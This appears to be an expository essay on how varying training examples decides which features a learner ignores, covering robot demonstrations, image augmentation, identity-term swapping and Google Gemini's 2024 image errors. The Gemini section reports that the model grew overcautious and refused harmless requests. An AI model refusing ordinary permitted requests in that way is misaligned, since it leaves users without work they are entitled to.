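# Who decides which features are incidental when demonstrations are varied

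## How varying a feature teaches a learner to ignore it

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a machine a task by performing it while the machine records. The person might take a robot by the arm and guide it through stacking one block on another, or steer it by remote control. Software then works out from the recording what the robot should do next time. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008) trace the approach to factory robotics at the beginning of the 1980s, where it emerged as a possible way to avoid programming every movement by hand.

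A demonstration is a recorded example of the desired behaviour, from which a learner infers what to do or what somebody wants. Every demonstration includes details unrelated to the task, such as the colour of the blocks, the light in the room, or where the teacher's hand started. A feature is any describable property of a situation or behaviour. It is incidental if it should not affect the behaviour the user wants, and essential if it should.

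A learner cannot tell from a single recording whether a feature is incidental, so teachers and engineers vary the feature across examples and keep the behaviour the same. When the blocks change colour and the stacking stays the same, the learner stops using colour. Its output is then invariant to colour, meaning that it stays the same when the colour changes. A feature that someone chooses to vary in this way is called an axis of variation. The method works, but somebody has to decide beforehand that the feature is incidental, and that decision can be wrong.

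Learners use demonstrations in two main ways. Some copy the behaviour directly by fitting a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Others, called value learners, use evidence such as demonstrations or choices to infer a person's preferences or reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. They then pick whatever scores highest. In the simplest models of either kind, the learner ignores a feature by giving it a weight of zero. If a robot's policy gives colour zero weight, the robot does the same thing whatever the colour, whereas a zero in the reward function means that colour never counts for or against any outcome, including outcomes that nobody demonstrated.

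### Why a few demonstrations fit many rules

*A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) works through a deliberately simple case in which a person steers a small wheeled robot to a red cube, grips and lifts it, then drives to a blue area and puts it down. The first step has four readings: go to any object, any red object, any cube, or only red cubes. The destination has two, any coloured area or only the blue one. Eight rules therefore fit the one recording, even though the designers had already limited the description of the world to a few properties such as type, colour and distance. Adding size would have doubled the count. In the experiment, the person used a dialog system to choose the intended rule, which was to take cubes of any colour to the blue area.

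A second demonstration would have ruled out some of the possible rules. Suppose the person now carries a green cube to the blue area. The colour has changed but the behaviour has not, so "only red cubes", "any red object" and every other rule that requires the object to be red no longer fit.

An example that keeps the behaviour and changes a feature removes the narrow rules but leaves broad ones such as "any cube" and "any object". A thousand cubes in a thousand colours will therefore never rule out "any object". To rule it out, the person has to leave a cylinder where it is when the robot could have taken it. Cobo, Zang and colleagues describe a related gap in *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*: showing one suitable action in a situation doesn't mark the other actions as unsuitable.

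Billing and Hellström write that more demonstrations reduce the ambiguity, but that the learner generally cannot tell which interpretation is correct without further information. It cannot even list the possible interpretations until someone has specified the relevant variables. Machine learning researchers use "bias" as a neutral term for any such extra ground for preferring one rule over another. Choosing which feature to vary is also a bias, but it is harder to recognise because it enters the system as more examples and so looks like evidence.

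### Reading constraints from variance

Roboticists have applied this reasoning statistically. According to Billard and colleagues, the common approach is to record several demonstrations of one skill under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays the same across them as essential.

In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard varied the demonstrations of a chess move. The teacher moved the robot's arm to grasp the white queen and push it two squares forward, starting from different hand positions. The recorded paths differ a good deal on the way to the queen, then agree closely once the hand grips it. Low variance marks a constraint, while high variance suggests that the movement is free to vary, though it can have other causes.

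Their basketball example is more instructive because the same feature goes from essential to incidental halfway through. A robot has to pick up a ball and drop it into a basket. The basket is fixed, but the ball starts in a different place each time. The ball's place is essential at the grasp, where the hand goes to the ball and its position relative to the ball hardly varies. At the drop, the hand ends up over the basket regardless of where the ball started, so the starting place is now incidental.

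Calinon and Billard (2007), in *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, combined such constraints by multiplying probability distributions, one for each object in the scene. For bell-shaped distributions, this gives a weighted average in which each object's weight is proportional to one over its variance. Suppose the demonstrations put the hand at 10 centimetres with variance 1 when measured relative to a cylinder, and at 30 centimetres with variance 9 when measured relative to a cube. The combined position is (10/1 + 30/9) / (1/1 + 1/9), which is 12 centimetres. The cube has little effect on the result at that moment, only because the hand's position relative to it varied so much.

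Billard and colleagues call the resulting set of weights a metric of imitation performance and describe it as a quantitative expression of the user's intentions. The robot looks for the movement that scores best on this metric, which is close to a reward function with its sign reversed.

The variance comes from two sets of choices that people make. One is the designers' choice of what to record, since varying the demonstrations can't reveal a constraint on something nobody recorded. Calinon, Guenter and Billard recorded joint angles, hand positions, hand positions relative to the object, and whether each hand was open or closed. They thought these variables were obvious for handling objects, but conceded that the choice may be harder in more complex tasks.

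The teacher chooses what to vary between demonstrations. Calinon and Billard had a teacher show a humanoid robot how to put a red cylinder on a yellow cube. After three demonstrations the robot could grasp the cylinder but still had trouble placing it. The teacher saw this and gave more demonstrations, with the cube starting in more widely scattered positions, and by the sixth attempt the robot could do both. Calinon and Billard say that success depends on the teacher providing "sufficient and appropriate variability". Drawing on work in psychology, they add that a teacher who wants to highlight the relevant features "must first recognize the features", and that people do many things well, such as riding a bicycle, without being able to explain them. This is a problem for the method, because a person's behaviour can depend on a feature that they would never think to vary.

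### How well people choose their demonstrations

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured how well untrained people supply variation. In their first experiment, thirty people guided a light robot arm through a small maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers divided into 140 points. A teacher's score was the share of those points from which the robot succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. The median score was 13.4% for people who saw a map after each demonstration showing where the robot would succeed or fail, and 7.6% for people who did not see the map.

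In the second experiment, 36 people recruited at a horticultural production site taught a larger robot to remove plants from a tray with a hundred places. Those who watched the robot attempt five well-spread test plants after every demonstration averaged 23.5%. Those with no feedback averaged 12.8%. The telling group is a third one, whose members could test the robot on any plant they liked: they averaged 15.3%, not much better than people who saw nothing. Left to themselves, novices did not know what to test. (Sena and Howard report gains of "169–180%", but by their own figures these are ratios, about 1.7 to 1.8 times the comparison score.)

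These studies tested whether people spread their demonstrations well across the range of a feature the researchers had already chosen (starting position in the maze, plant position in the tray). They did not test whether people could work out which features to vary. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect people who struggle to cover the range of a given feature to be good at choosing features, and Sena and Howard list the difficulty of identifying the task the user really has in mind as a limitation of their framework.

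Software can infer from the teacher's actions which features are irrelevant, instead of relying on the teacher's judgement. Cobo and colleagues did this for two video games, using a procedure that discards features that do little to help predict what the player does. In Pong it discarded the position of the opponent's paddle, which had not influenced the teacher's play. In Frogger, where the player steers a frog across a road and a river, it cut 306 features describing the screen to between 9 and 12. The output amounts to a relevance mask, a yes-or-no list of which features the learner should attend to. A second program then learned to play from the retained features alone and won about 97% of its games, compared with 31% to 55% for the fourteen human players.

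Two details make that less reassuring as a model for learning what people want. With only the best player's games, the procedure missed one of the five features that matter most, and the success rate fell to 88%. The second program also had the game's own reward to learn from, with points for reaching the goal and a penalty for dying, so omitting an important feature could show up as lost games. A value learner has no such independent score, because the reward is what it has to infer.

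### Copying the old action or acting again

The early roboticists varied their examples by moving the ball and having a person pick it up again. Editing the recording takes less work, and the word "variation" covers both methods.

Augmentation means altering a recorded example, for instance by recolouring an object, while keeping its original action or label. The designer thereby asserts that the change makes no difference, although nobody has acted in the altered scene. In a fresh demonstration, a person acts in the varied situation and can respond to the change. If the feature matters to that person, they may act differently, which would be a counterexample to the assumption that the feature is incidental.

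For most features in most tasks, the copied action is the one the person would have taken anyway, so augmentation gives the right answer with much less effort. But even colour, which seems about as safe to vary as any feature, can matter. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) gives the example of a house rule that the knife with the red handle must never go in the dishwasher, because it will rust. A designer who recoloured knife handles at random would erase that rule from the training data.

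The arithmetic is easiest to see with a single number. A user carries a red cup across the kitchen at speed 1.0. Let c be 0 for a red cup and 1 for a blue one, and let the learner fit a straight line,

speed = a + b × c

where b is the weight on colour. With the red cup alone, a is 1.0 and b could be anything, since c is zero in all the data. Colour is at this point an underspecified feature: it matters to the person, but the demonstrations say little about it. A learner that keeps track of its own uncertainty could at least register that it has no evidence about blue cups, and slow down when it meets one.

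Now the designer recolours the cup blue and copies the speed, so the data are (red, 1.0) and (blue, 1.0). The best fit is a = 1.0 and b = 0, with no training error. But this user keeps hot drinks in the blue cups and would have carried them at 0.4. The robot carries every real blue cup at 1.0, an error of 0.6 each time. Nobody can find that error by studying the data. A thousand more recoloured copies would only make the estimate of b = 0 look more certain, and the robot would score perfectly on a test set made by the same recolouring. Cobo and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, their procedure never removes a feature if losing it would worsen predictions of the teacher's actions. That guarantee would hold here even if the procedure removed colour, because colour does not help to predict the copied speeds.

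If the designer replaces the copy with a fresh demonstration, putting a real blue cup of tea on the counter, the user carries it at 0.4. The data are then (red, 1.0) and (blue, 0.4), and the fit is a = 1.0 and b = −0.6, with zero error on both cups. The weight on colour returns without the user having to mention colour or heat.

Mixing the two procedures gives a result between theirs. With nine recoloured copies and one fresh demonstration, the fitted speed for blue cups is the average of nine 1.0s and one 0.4, which is 0.94, so b is only −0.06 and the robot still carries the tea far too fast. But the blue examples now have different speeds, and the fit misses the fresh one by 0.54. A designer who examines that example instead of discarding it as noise could find the mistake.

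Fresh demonstrations do not always help. If an employee of the designer carries the blue cup without knowing what blue cups are for, they will carry it at 1.0, and the data will be identical to the recoloured data. The same happens if the user carries the cup but doesn't notice that it is blue, or if the cup is empty because this is only a recording session. Colour matters in this kitchen as a sign of heat, so even the user may react wrongly when a scene changes the colour without the heat.

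The learner must also be able to represent the feature. If the recording leaves out colour, the learner has two examples that look identical, one at 1.0 and one at 0.4. The best it can do is 0.7 for every cup, which is too slow for red and too fast for blue. Here the training error is 0.3 on each example, which shows that something is missing but not what.

### Designer, demonstrator and user

The cup example involves three roles. The designer builds the training process, the demonstrator gives the examples, and the user is the person the system serves. In the kitchen where the user carries the tea, the demonstrator and the user are the same person. A common definition of the field assumes this. Calinon's *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* describes the field as transferring skills to a machine by relying on "demonstrations from a user". When a company collects its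 demonstrations from paid staff and sells the robot to strangers, the roles may belong to three different people, and the one who knows about the blue cups may never meet the other two.

Pooling many demonstrators does not solve this by itself. In one version of their method, Cobo and colleagues kept a feature only if it helped predict the play of at least half of the demonstrators. That is sensible for Frogger, since every player wants to get the frog across. In kitchens, the same rule would drop cup colour if it mattered to six households out of fourteen.

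It helps to ask four questions about any system trained on varied examples: who chose which feature to vary, whether they varied the recording or the situation in which a person acted, to whom the feature mattered, and how anyone found that out. For the recoloured cup, the designer chose colour and edited the recording, and colour mattered to the user. Nobody finds that out until the robot carries a user's tea at two and a half times the speed they would have chosen.

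## Colour and rotation in image training: one list for every later user

The designers of general-purpose image models know less about how their work will be used than a company that recolours cups in its training data for a kitchen robot. They train one large network on many unlabelled photographs and release it for other people, who may adapt it to name birds, find faces or sort plants. During training the designers alter the photographs at random, using crops, mirror flips, colour shifts and other changes. Their list of alterations amounts to a list of features that no later user is supposed to need.

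### Two copies of one photograph

Much of this work uses contrastive training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, set out the steps. The software makes two altered copies of a photograph, drawing each alteration at random from the list. One copy of a bird might be a bluish close-up of the head, the other a grey, mirrored view of the whole body. A network called the encoder turns each copy into a string of numbers, its representation, and a smaller network turns that into an embedding, which is a direction in space. The dot product of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

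loss = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

Here q is the embedding of one copy, k⁺ is the embedding of the other, each k⁻ is the embedding of a different photograph, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near embeddings from far ones. The loss is low when q is close to k⁺ and far from every k⁻.

Suppose the photograph shows a yellow bird, the second copy has come out blue, the only other photograph is of a lemon, and τ is 0.2. An encoder that records only colour gives the two birds a similarity of 0 and the yellow bird and the lemon a similarity of 1, for a loss of 5.0. If it weighs colour and shape equally, both similarities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it records only shape, the loss is 0.007. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards shape and away from colour, although nobody has written down that colour is unimportant.

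The designer has declared the two copies to be the same thing. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) states this as an assumption of the method, which requires a way to sample pairs that "should have similar representations". The designer copied the speed for the recoloured cup, but here there is no action or label to copy, so the designer uses the photograph's identity instead.

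A later user typically freezes the encoder and fits a simple classifier to its output, using their own labelled pictures. If the encoder gives the same output for a yellow bird and a red one, no classifier working from that output can tell them apart.

If the designer leaves colour alone, the network can match two crops of one photograph by their colours, which are usually the same, and learn little about what the crops show. Xiao and colleagues describe a delicate balance between allowing this kind of shortcut and removing a source of information. Colour shifts are on the list partly to make training work, whether or not colour is incidental to anybody.

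The list was chosen by test scores, without asking users. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) describe a rough consensus on alterations that do well on standard recognition tests, especially ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) call the usual treatment of invariance "ad hoc and opportunistic", since people pick whichever alterations raise the validation score.

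### Which way is up, and what colour is the bird

Rotation shows most clearly what later users can lose. Xiao and colleagues trained a common contrastive method, MoCo, on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs in a hundred classes, once with the usual alterations and once with random quarter turns added. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on it to identify which of four orientations a picture was in, a task that matters for software that displays photographs. Adding the turns lowered accuracy on this task from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy at naming objects fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so a designer who measured only that would have seen little sign of the loss.

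The standard worry about colour shifts is that they make birds harder to classify, because many species share a shape and differ in plumage. In *MAST*, Huang, Goh and colleagues (2023) removed the five standard alterations from MoCo's list one at a time and measured the effect on several later tasks. Removing colour shifts improved the classification of 200 bird species but worsened results on other tasks, such as object detection. Random cropping helped on every task they tested.

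The value of colour information is harder to judge. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, MoCo with the standard list identified 36.7% of the birds correctly, and a version they designed to retain colour and rotation identified 39.6%. On a broader set of 1,010 species, the scores were 36.2% and 44.0%. On flowers, they were 67.9% and 70.9% with five labelled examples of each kind. But the new version had also trained with rotation, which the original had not. When Xiao and colleagues trained ordinary MoCo with colour shifts, rotation and texture changes together, it scored 72.1% on flowers, the same as their own method with the same three. On the 1,010 species, their method still scored higher, at 41.7% against 39.5%. So the flower gain seems to come from adding alterations, and the case for keeping colour rests on the other results.

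In a broader comparison, Ericsson and Gouk trained three otherwise identical networks on ImageNet: one with all five standard alterations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour shifts, greyscale and blur. The table shows how these three, a combination of them, and an untrained network scored on three later tasks. For facial landmarks (points such as the corners of the eyes), the score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

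| Alterations during training | Flowers, accuracy | Everyday objects, accuracy | Facial landmarks, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Crops and flips | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Colour shifts, greyscale, blur | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Three trained networks combined | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The third network is no better at flowers than one with random weights. It trails the crop-and-flip network by 54 points on flowers but only 8 on everyday objects, as one would expect if colour identifies flowers and the network has lost that information. It is also the best of the three at finding points on a face, a task that depends on position and very little on colour. The network trained with the standard list ranks second on faces, well below what the same method can achieve.

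On flowers, however, the network trained with all five alterations, including colour shifts, still beat the crop-and-flip network, 0.83 to 0.74. The colour shortcut is a likely reason, because with the colours left intact, the crop-and-flip network could match many copies without learning petals or leaves. A designer who removed colour shifts because colour matters for flowers would have given the botanist a worse network.

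Varying a feature rarely removes it completely. On computer-generated scenes, the representation from the third network still predicted an object's colour with an R² of 0.56, against 0.93 for the crop-and-flip network. *SEIS* (2026) reports that in networks trained to classify, geometric alterations raised a measure of invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, and also raised a measure of how well the network preserved geometric information from about 0.45 to 0.62. Contrastive training makes a varied feature harder to recover, by an amount that depends on the layer, the method and what else is on the list.

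### Features that nobody put on the list

Real photographs vary in too many ways to attribute an effect cleanly to any one of them, so Speicher and colleagues built images whose variation they controlled. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and cars, and pasted one of ten small objects at a random place on each. The pasted object had no connection with the class. They trained a network to name the class, then froze everything but its last layer and retrained that layer to name the pasted object.

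A network trained to classify photographs with objects pasted on them recognised the objects 15% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A second network, trained on the same photographs without the objects, managed 56%. The first network did worse despite having seen the objects throughout its training, because they had been noise in the task it was learning. Likewise, networks trained to name the objects identified the photograph's class 13% of the time if they had trained with photographs in the background, and 28% if they had trained on black backgrounds.

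These networks learned from labels rather than by matching copies, so the effect is not limited to contrastive training. No list named the pasted objects as something to ignore, but the networks learned to ignore them because they varied independently of what the pretraining task rewarded. Speicher and colleagues found that the network became noticeably more invariant even when only a few of the training images contained an irrelevant object. In an ordinary collection of photographs, many things vary independently of the label, and the designer will not have thought about most of them.

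A user can sometimes undo the damage by retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer. In Speicher and colleagues' tests, starting with the right invariances mattered less as the retraining data grew. This helps users with many labelled pictures, who need someone else's network least.

An encoder's score on its original task doesn't reveal what information it has lost. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a check that appends a tally of the picture's colours to a classifier's representation and has the final layer ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, yet on CIFAR-10 the measured sensitivity to colour shifts rose by 0.13. Two encoders can therefore have identical scores while only one keeps the colour information a birdwatcher needs.

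### What an average hides

The birdwatcher's task is separate and could be tested separately, but harm can also fall on a few classes within the designer's own test. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs, varying the cropping from none to crops that might keep as little as 8% of the picture, and averaged twenty networks at each setting. More severe cropping raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The effect carried over to other people's data. When they froze the encoder and used it on a collection of 10,000 species, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

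With a thousand classes, a loss of 22 points in one of them lowers the average by 0.022 points. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, give figures from which one can do the sum for a larger group. Going from mild cropping to the standard setting, accuracy on the fifty worst-affected classes fell from 59.11% to 53.93%, while on the other 950 it rose from 75.47% to 77.99%. The change in the average is

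0.05 × (−5.18) + 0.95 × (+2.52) = −0.26 + 2.39 = +2.13

A designer who looks only at the average sees a gain of two points and keeps the standard setting.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that much of the reported harm was an artefact of the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several things or could go by several names. With labels that human annotators had rechecked and that allowed more than one right answer, the loss on the fifty worst classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. The barn spider, one of the original headline cases, did best under the heaviest cropping once the network's other acceptable answers were counted as correct.

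Cropping can still teach a network the wrong label. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Balestriero and colleagues prove that if an alteration changes the right answer, a network that perfectly fits the copied answers must be wrong. Here the error affects people who want to recognise wheels, even though cropping does not harm the recognition of cars.

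This explains why classes that cropping had hurt went on declining when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. When Kirichenko and colleagues reran that policy, accuracy on the fifty worst classes was 43.02%, almost eleven points below the standard setting. They then changed the cropping for the fifty classes to which the network was wrongly assigning the most additional images. Accuracy on the damaged classes rose to 56.34%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. They advise designers to train a second network with milder alterations and compare the two networks' mistakes class by class.

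*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the same question to methods that blend two images, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the gaps between classes on five data sets. All of these checks start from a list of classes. If a fruit grower needs to separate ripe plums from unripe ones but both are labelled "plum", the class-by-class figures will not show the loss either.

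Balestriero and colleagues also found uneven effects from weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that doesn't single out any feature of the picture, so cropping isn't the only cause.

### Keeping the feature and choosing later

If no single list suits everyone, the designer can try to keep each feature in a form that later users can use or ignore. Xiao and colleagues' method does this by changing which copies of a picture count as a match. When the list contains rotation and colour, the software makes a reference copy and three others: one with a new angle and new colours, one with the same angle and new colours, and one with a new angle and the same colours. The network has three embedding spaces. In the first, all the copies count as a match, as usual. In the second, only the copy at the same angle matches the reference and the others count as different pictures, so that space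 has to record the angle. The third space records colour in the same way.

A shared encoder feeds all three spaces, so it has to retain both features. On the which-way-up test, this version scored 65.2%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary MoCo with rotation and 61.1% without it. On objects, it scored less than a point below MoCo without rotation. Later users do not have to name the features they need, because their labelled examples determine which parts of the representation the classifier relies on.

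The designer still decides which features get a space. Xiao and colleagues gave one each to colour, rotation and texture, but not to cropping, flipping or blur, so the network still learned to disregard those. Adding spaces takes more computation, as Huang and colleagues point out. They instead keep a single embedding of 4,096 numbers and learn a mask for each alteration, which picks out the numbers that have to match when that alteration is applied. This takes little enough computation that they ran it with fifteen alterations. They describe the result as needing no knowledge of the later task, which is fair, but someone still had to choose the fifteen alterations.

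Other designers add a second training goal, equivariance. A representation is equivariant to a change if the change shifts it in a regular way, so it keeps information about the change. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) warns that strict invariance can discard colour and location, and trains invariant and equivariant features together. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the usual matching loss at the end of the network and adds an equivariance term at a middle layer. In both methods, the designer still has to specify the transformations.

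The simplest fix is to train several networks with different lists and join their outputs. Ericsson and Gouk's combination of three networks averaged 0.71 over six tasks, compared with 0.67 for the standard network. Joining three copies of the standard network gave 0.69, so about half of the improvement came from size alone. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) tests a similar combination for colour, joining a network trained with the usual colour shifts to one trained with a different kind. In this approach, the designer chooses which networks to train, and every user has to run all of them.

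None of this has displaced the fixed list. *Soft Equivariance Regularization* (2026) still describes invariance over a predefined set of alterations as the predominant approach. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) notes that different tasks may need "dramatically different augmentations" and that there is little theory on how to choose them. It includes a theorem for deriving the best alterations for certain methods, but the derivation starts from the desired representation, which a designer without a user doesn't have.

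The newest work lets the user choose in words which features matter. *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026) describes a network that regroups images according to a typed phrase. Without a phrase, it groups people with inanimate objects, but given "eye", it groups them with animals. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) describes a method for embeddings from CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images. A search with a picture of a fruit normally returns the same kind of fruit, but adding the word "style" returns different fruits in the same artistic style.

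This lets the person who knows what the picture is for decide which features matter when they need it. But they must know which feature matters and have a word for it. Transforming a finished embedding also only rearranges what the embedding already contains, so a birdwatcher who types "plumage colour" can't search by it if the encoder discarded colour during training.

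## Identity terms in training text and people in generated images

Designers of language software also alter their training examples, often for a moral reason. They do not want the software to treat people differently because of gender, religion or ethnicity, so they swap the words that reveal these attributes and keep each example's label. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced this method as counterfactual data augmentation. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which a program swaps 124 pairs of gendered words, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also yields "the man cleaned the kitchen". Training on both sentences should weaken the model's association between women and kitchens.

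### A swap that works

In the sentence "The lawyer paid the cleaner because she had finished the work", a reader knows that "she" is the cleaner, and would know this just as well if the pronoun were "he". Software that links pronouns to people often relies on gender stereotypes about occupations instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 such test sentences covering forty occupations. On the harder type of sentence, a neural network scored 74.9 out of 100 when the right answer fitted the stereotype for the occupation and 47.7 when it went against it.

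More than 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns in the network's training texts were male. Zhao and colleagues made a copy of the texts with every gender reversed and trained the network on both versions. They also replaced names with codes and used word representations that had been adjusted to remove gender associations. The two scores became 62.4 and 60.3, while the score on ordinary text fell only slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5. Their average stayed at 61.3, so the network had not improved on these sentences overall, but it no longer did much better when the stereotype held.

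Adding the gender-reversed texts accounted for much of the reduction in the gap. On a separate half of the test sentences, the gap was 21.3 points with coded names alone and 5.9 points with both.

The method works here because the label records which person the pronoun refers to, and a consistent swap doesn't change that. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* states the assumption that the labels stay the same if the program generates the new sentences properly. A crude program would turn a passage about Queen Elizabeth into one about a king called Elizabeth, so an improved version leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person.

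### When the swap changes the right answer

The assumption is less safe when the label is a judgement about what someone said. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied software that flags toxic comments on internet forums. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, because words like "gay" appear so often in abusive comments. They proposed counterfactual token fairness, a standard that allows the prediction to change only slightly when one identity term is swapped for another.

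The standard of equal predictions fails for some pairs of sentences. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores them equally is wrong about at least one. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that applying the standard to them can harm the more vulnerable group.

They compared three ways of making a classifier ignore identity. One adds swapped copies with the original labels. Another, blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The last, logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss:

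loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here f(x) is the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, g(x) is the same prediction in log odds, J is the usual loss for error against the correct label y, x′ is the comment with its identity term swapped, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose people have labelled "That's so gay" toxic and "That's so straight" harmless, and the classifier can give each sentence any score. With λ at 0.05, the total loss is lowest when the classifier rates them 90% and 10% likely to be toxic. Once λ reaches 0.25, the loss is lowest when it rates both at 50%, even though the data contains the correct labels. Garg and colleagues tested λ at 0.05, 1 and 5.

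The table shows their results for the 35 identity terms used in training. The gap is the average change in predicted probability when a term is swapped.

| Method | Gap, harmless comments | Gap, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.241 | 98% | 2% |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.155 | 82% | 11% |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 61% | 61% |
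| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 14% | 14% |

Copying labels had a weak effect, and on a set of artificial harmless sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing closed the gap as intended and fixed the result for the sentence that prompted the inquiry, but it also closed the gap on toxic comments, where some of the difference had been correct.

As with the barn spiders, the overall score did not reveal the new errors, since every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964 on the standard measure. Garg and colleagues found them by reading the misclassified comments. Among test comments containing identity terms, the λ = 5 classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The classifier also corrected 20 of the baseline's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

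To limit the penalty to harmless swaps, Garg and colleagues tried penalising differences only on non-toxic comments, because they expected most asymmetric pairs to be toxic. With λ at 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly identical representations for the identity terms, so it could no longer distinguish them in any comment. A designer who trains a learner to ignore a word in one context may therefore make it ignore that word in every context.

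The designer's list also determines who benefits. On twelve identity terms left out of training, including "Christian", the best method reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076. The blind classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a 16% chance of being toxic, against 61% for the same sentence about Jewish or Muslim people. Training treated the listed terms as interchangeable, so a comment about a sexual orientation could become one about a religion. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticises a similar habit in fairness research, which often measures and treats racism, sexism, ableism and ageism the same way.

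### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot made the same kind of mistake in public, about three weeks after Google launched a feature for generating pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gives the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He writes that Google tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people. Gemini's users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

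Varying ethnicity is a sensible default when a user asks for a picture of footballers, because the request leaves ethnicity open and a system that always drew white footballers would also be making a choice on the user's behalf. But Gemini varied ethnicity in historical scenes too. Raghavan names no specific request in his post, but Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Users could see the error because they knew roughly what these people had looked like. The pictures went viral, and Google stopped Gemini generating images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

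Raghavan gave two causes the next day. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became too cautious and refused harmless requests. He promised significant improvement and extensive testing before the feature returned. In a note to staff that NPR reviewed and Michigan Public (2024) carried, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and adversarial testing.

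The comparison with varied training data is limited because Google varied the people in the output and did not publish the training details. "Tuned" could refer to altered examples, a reward for variety or instructions added to the user's request. Whichever it was, somebody at Google had decided that ethnicity could vary when the user did not specify it.

Raghavan says that Gemini should follow a request that names an attribute, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", and should also be accurate about people in particular cultural or historical contexts. Software can handle a named attribute by checking for the word. A request for Viking warriors contains no such word, because the person making it sees no need for one. People leave out an attribute when they don't care about it or when the context already implies it, and its absence from the text doesn't show which reason applies.

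Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in other systems in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, with records of the races or genders involved, and asked two image generators to draw them. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was 64.9% accurate about which racial groups were present when given a plain request, and about 56.5% accurate when the request also asked for diversity, so the diversity instruction accounts for only part of the error. When a language model first looked up the event in Wikipedia and added the missing facts to the request, accuracy about race rose to about 69%, higher than with the plain request. The gender results are harder to trust because, under one of the diversity prompts, the published figures for the two generators are identical to the last decimal.

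### Testing when groups should be treated alike

If the same attribute is incidental in one question and essential in another, a test has to include both kinds of question. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike, so a model could pass those 32 by ignoring identity.

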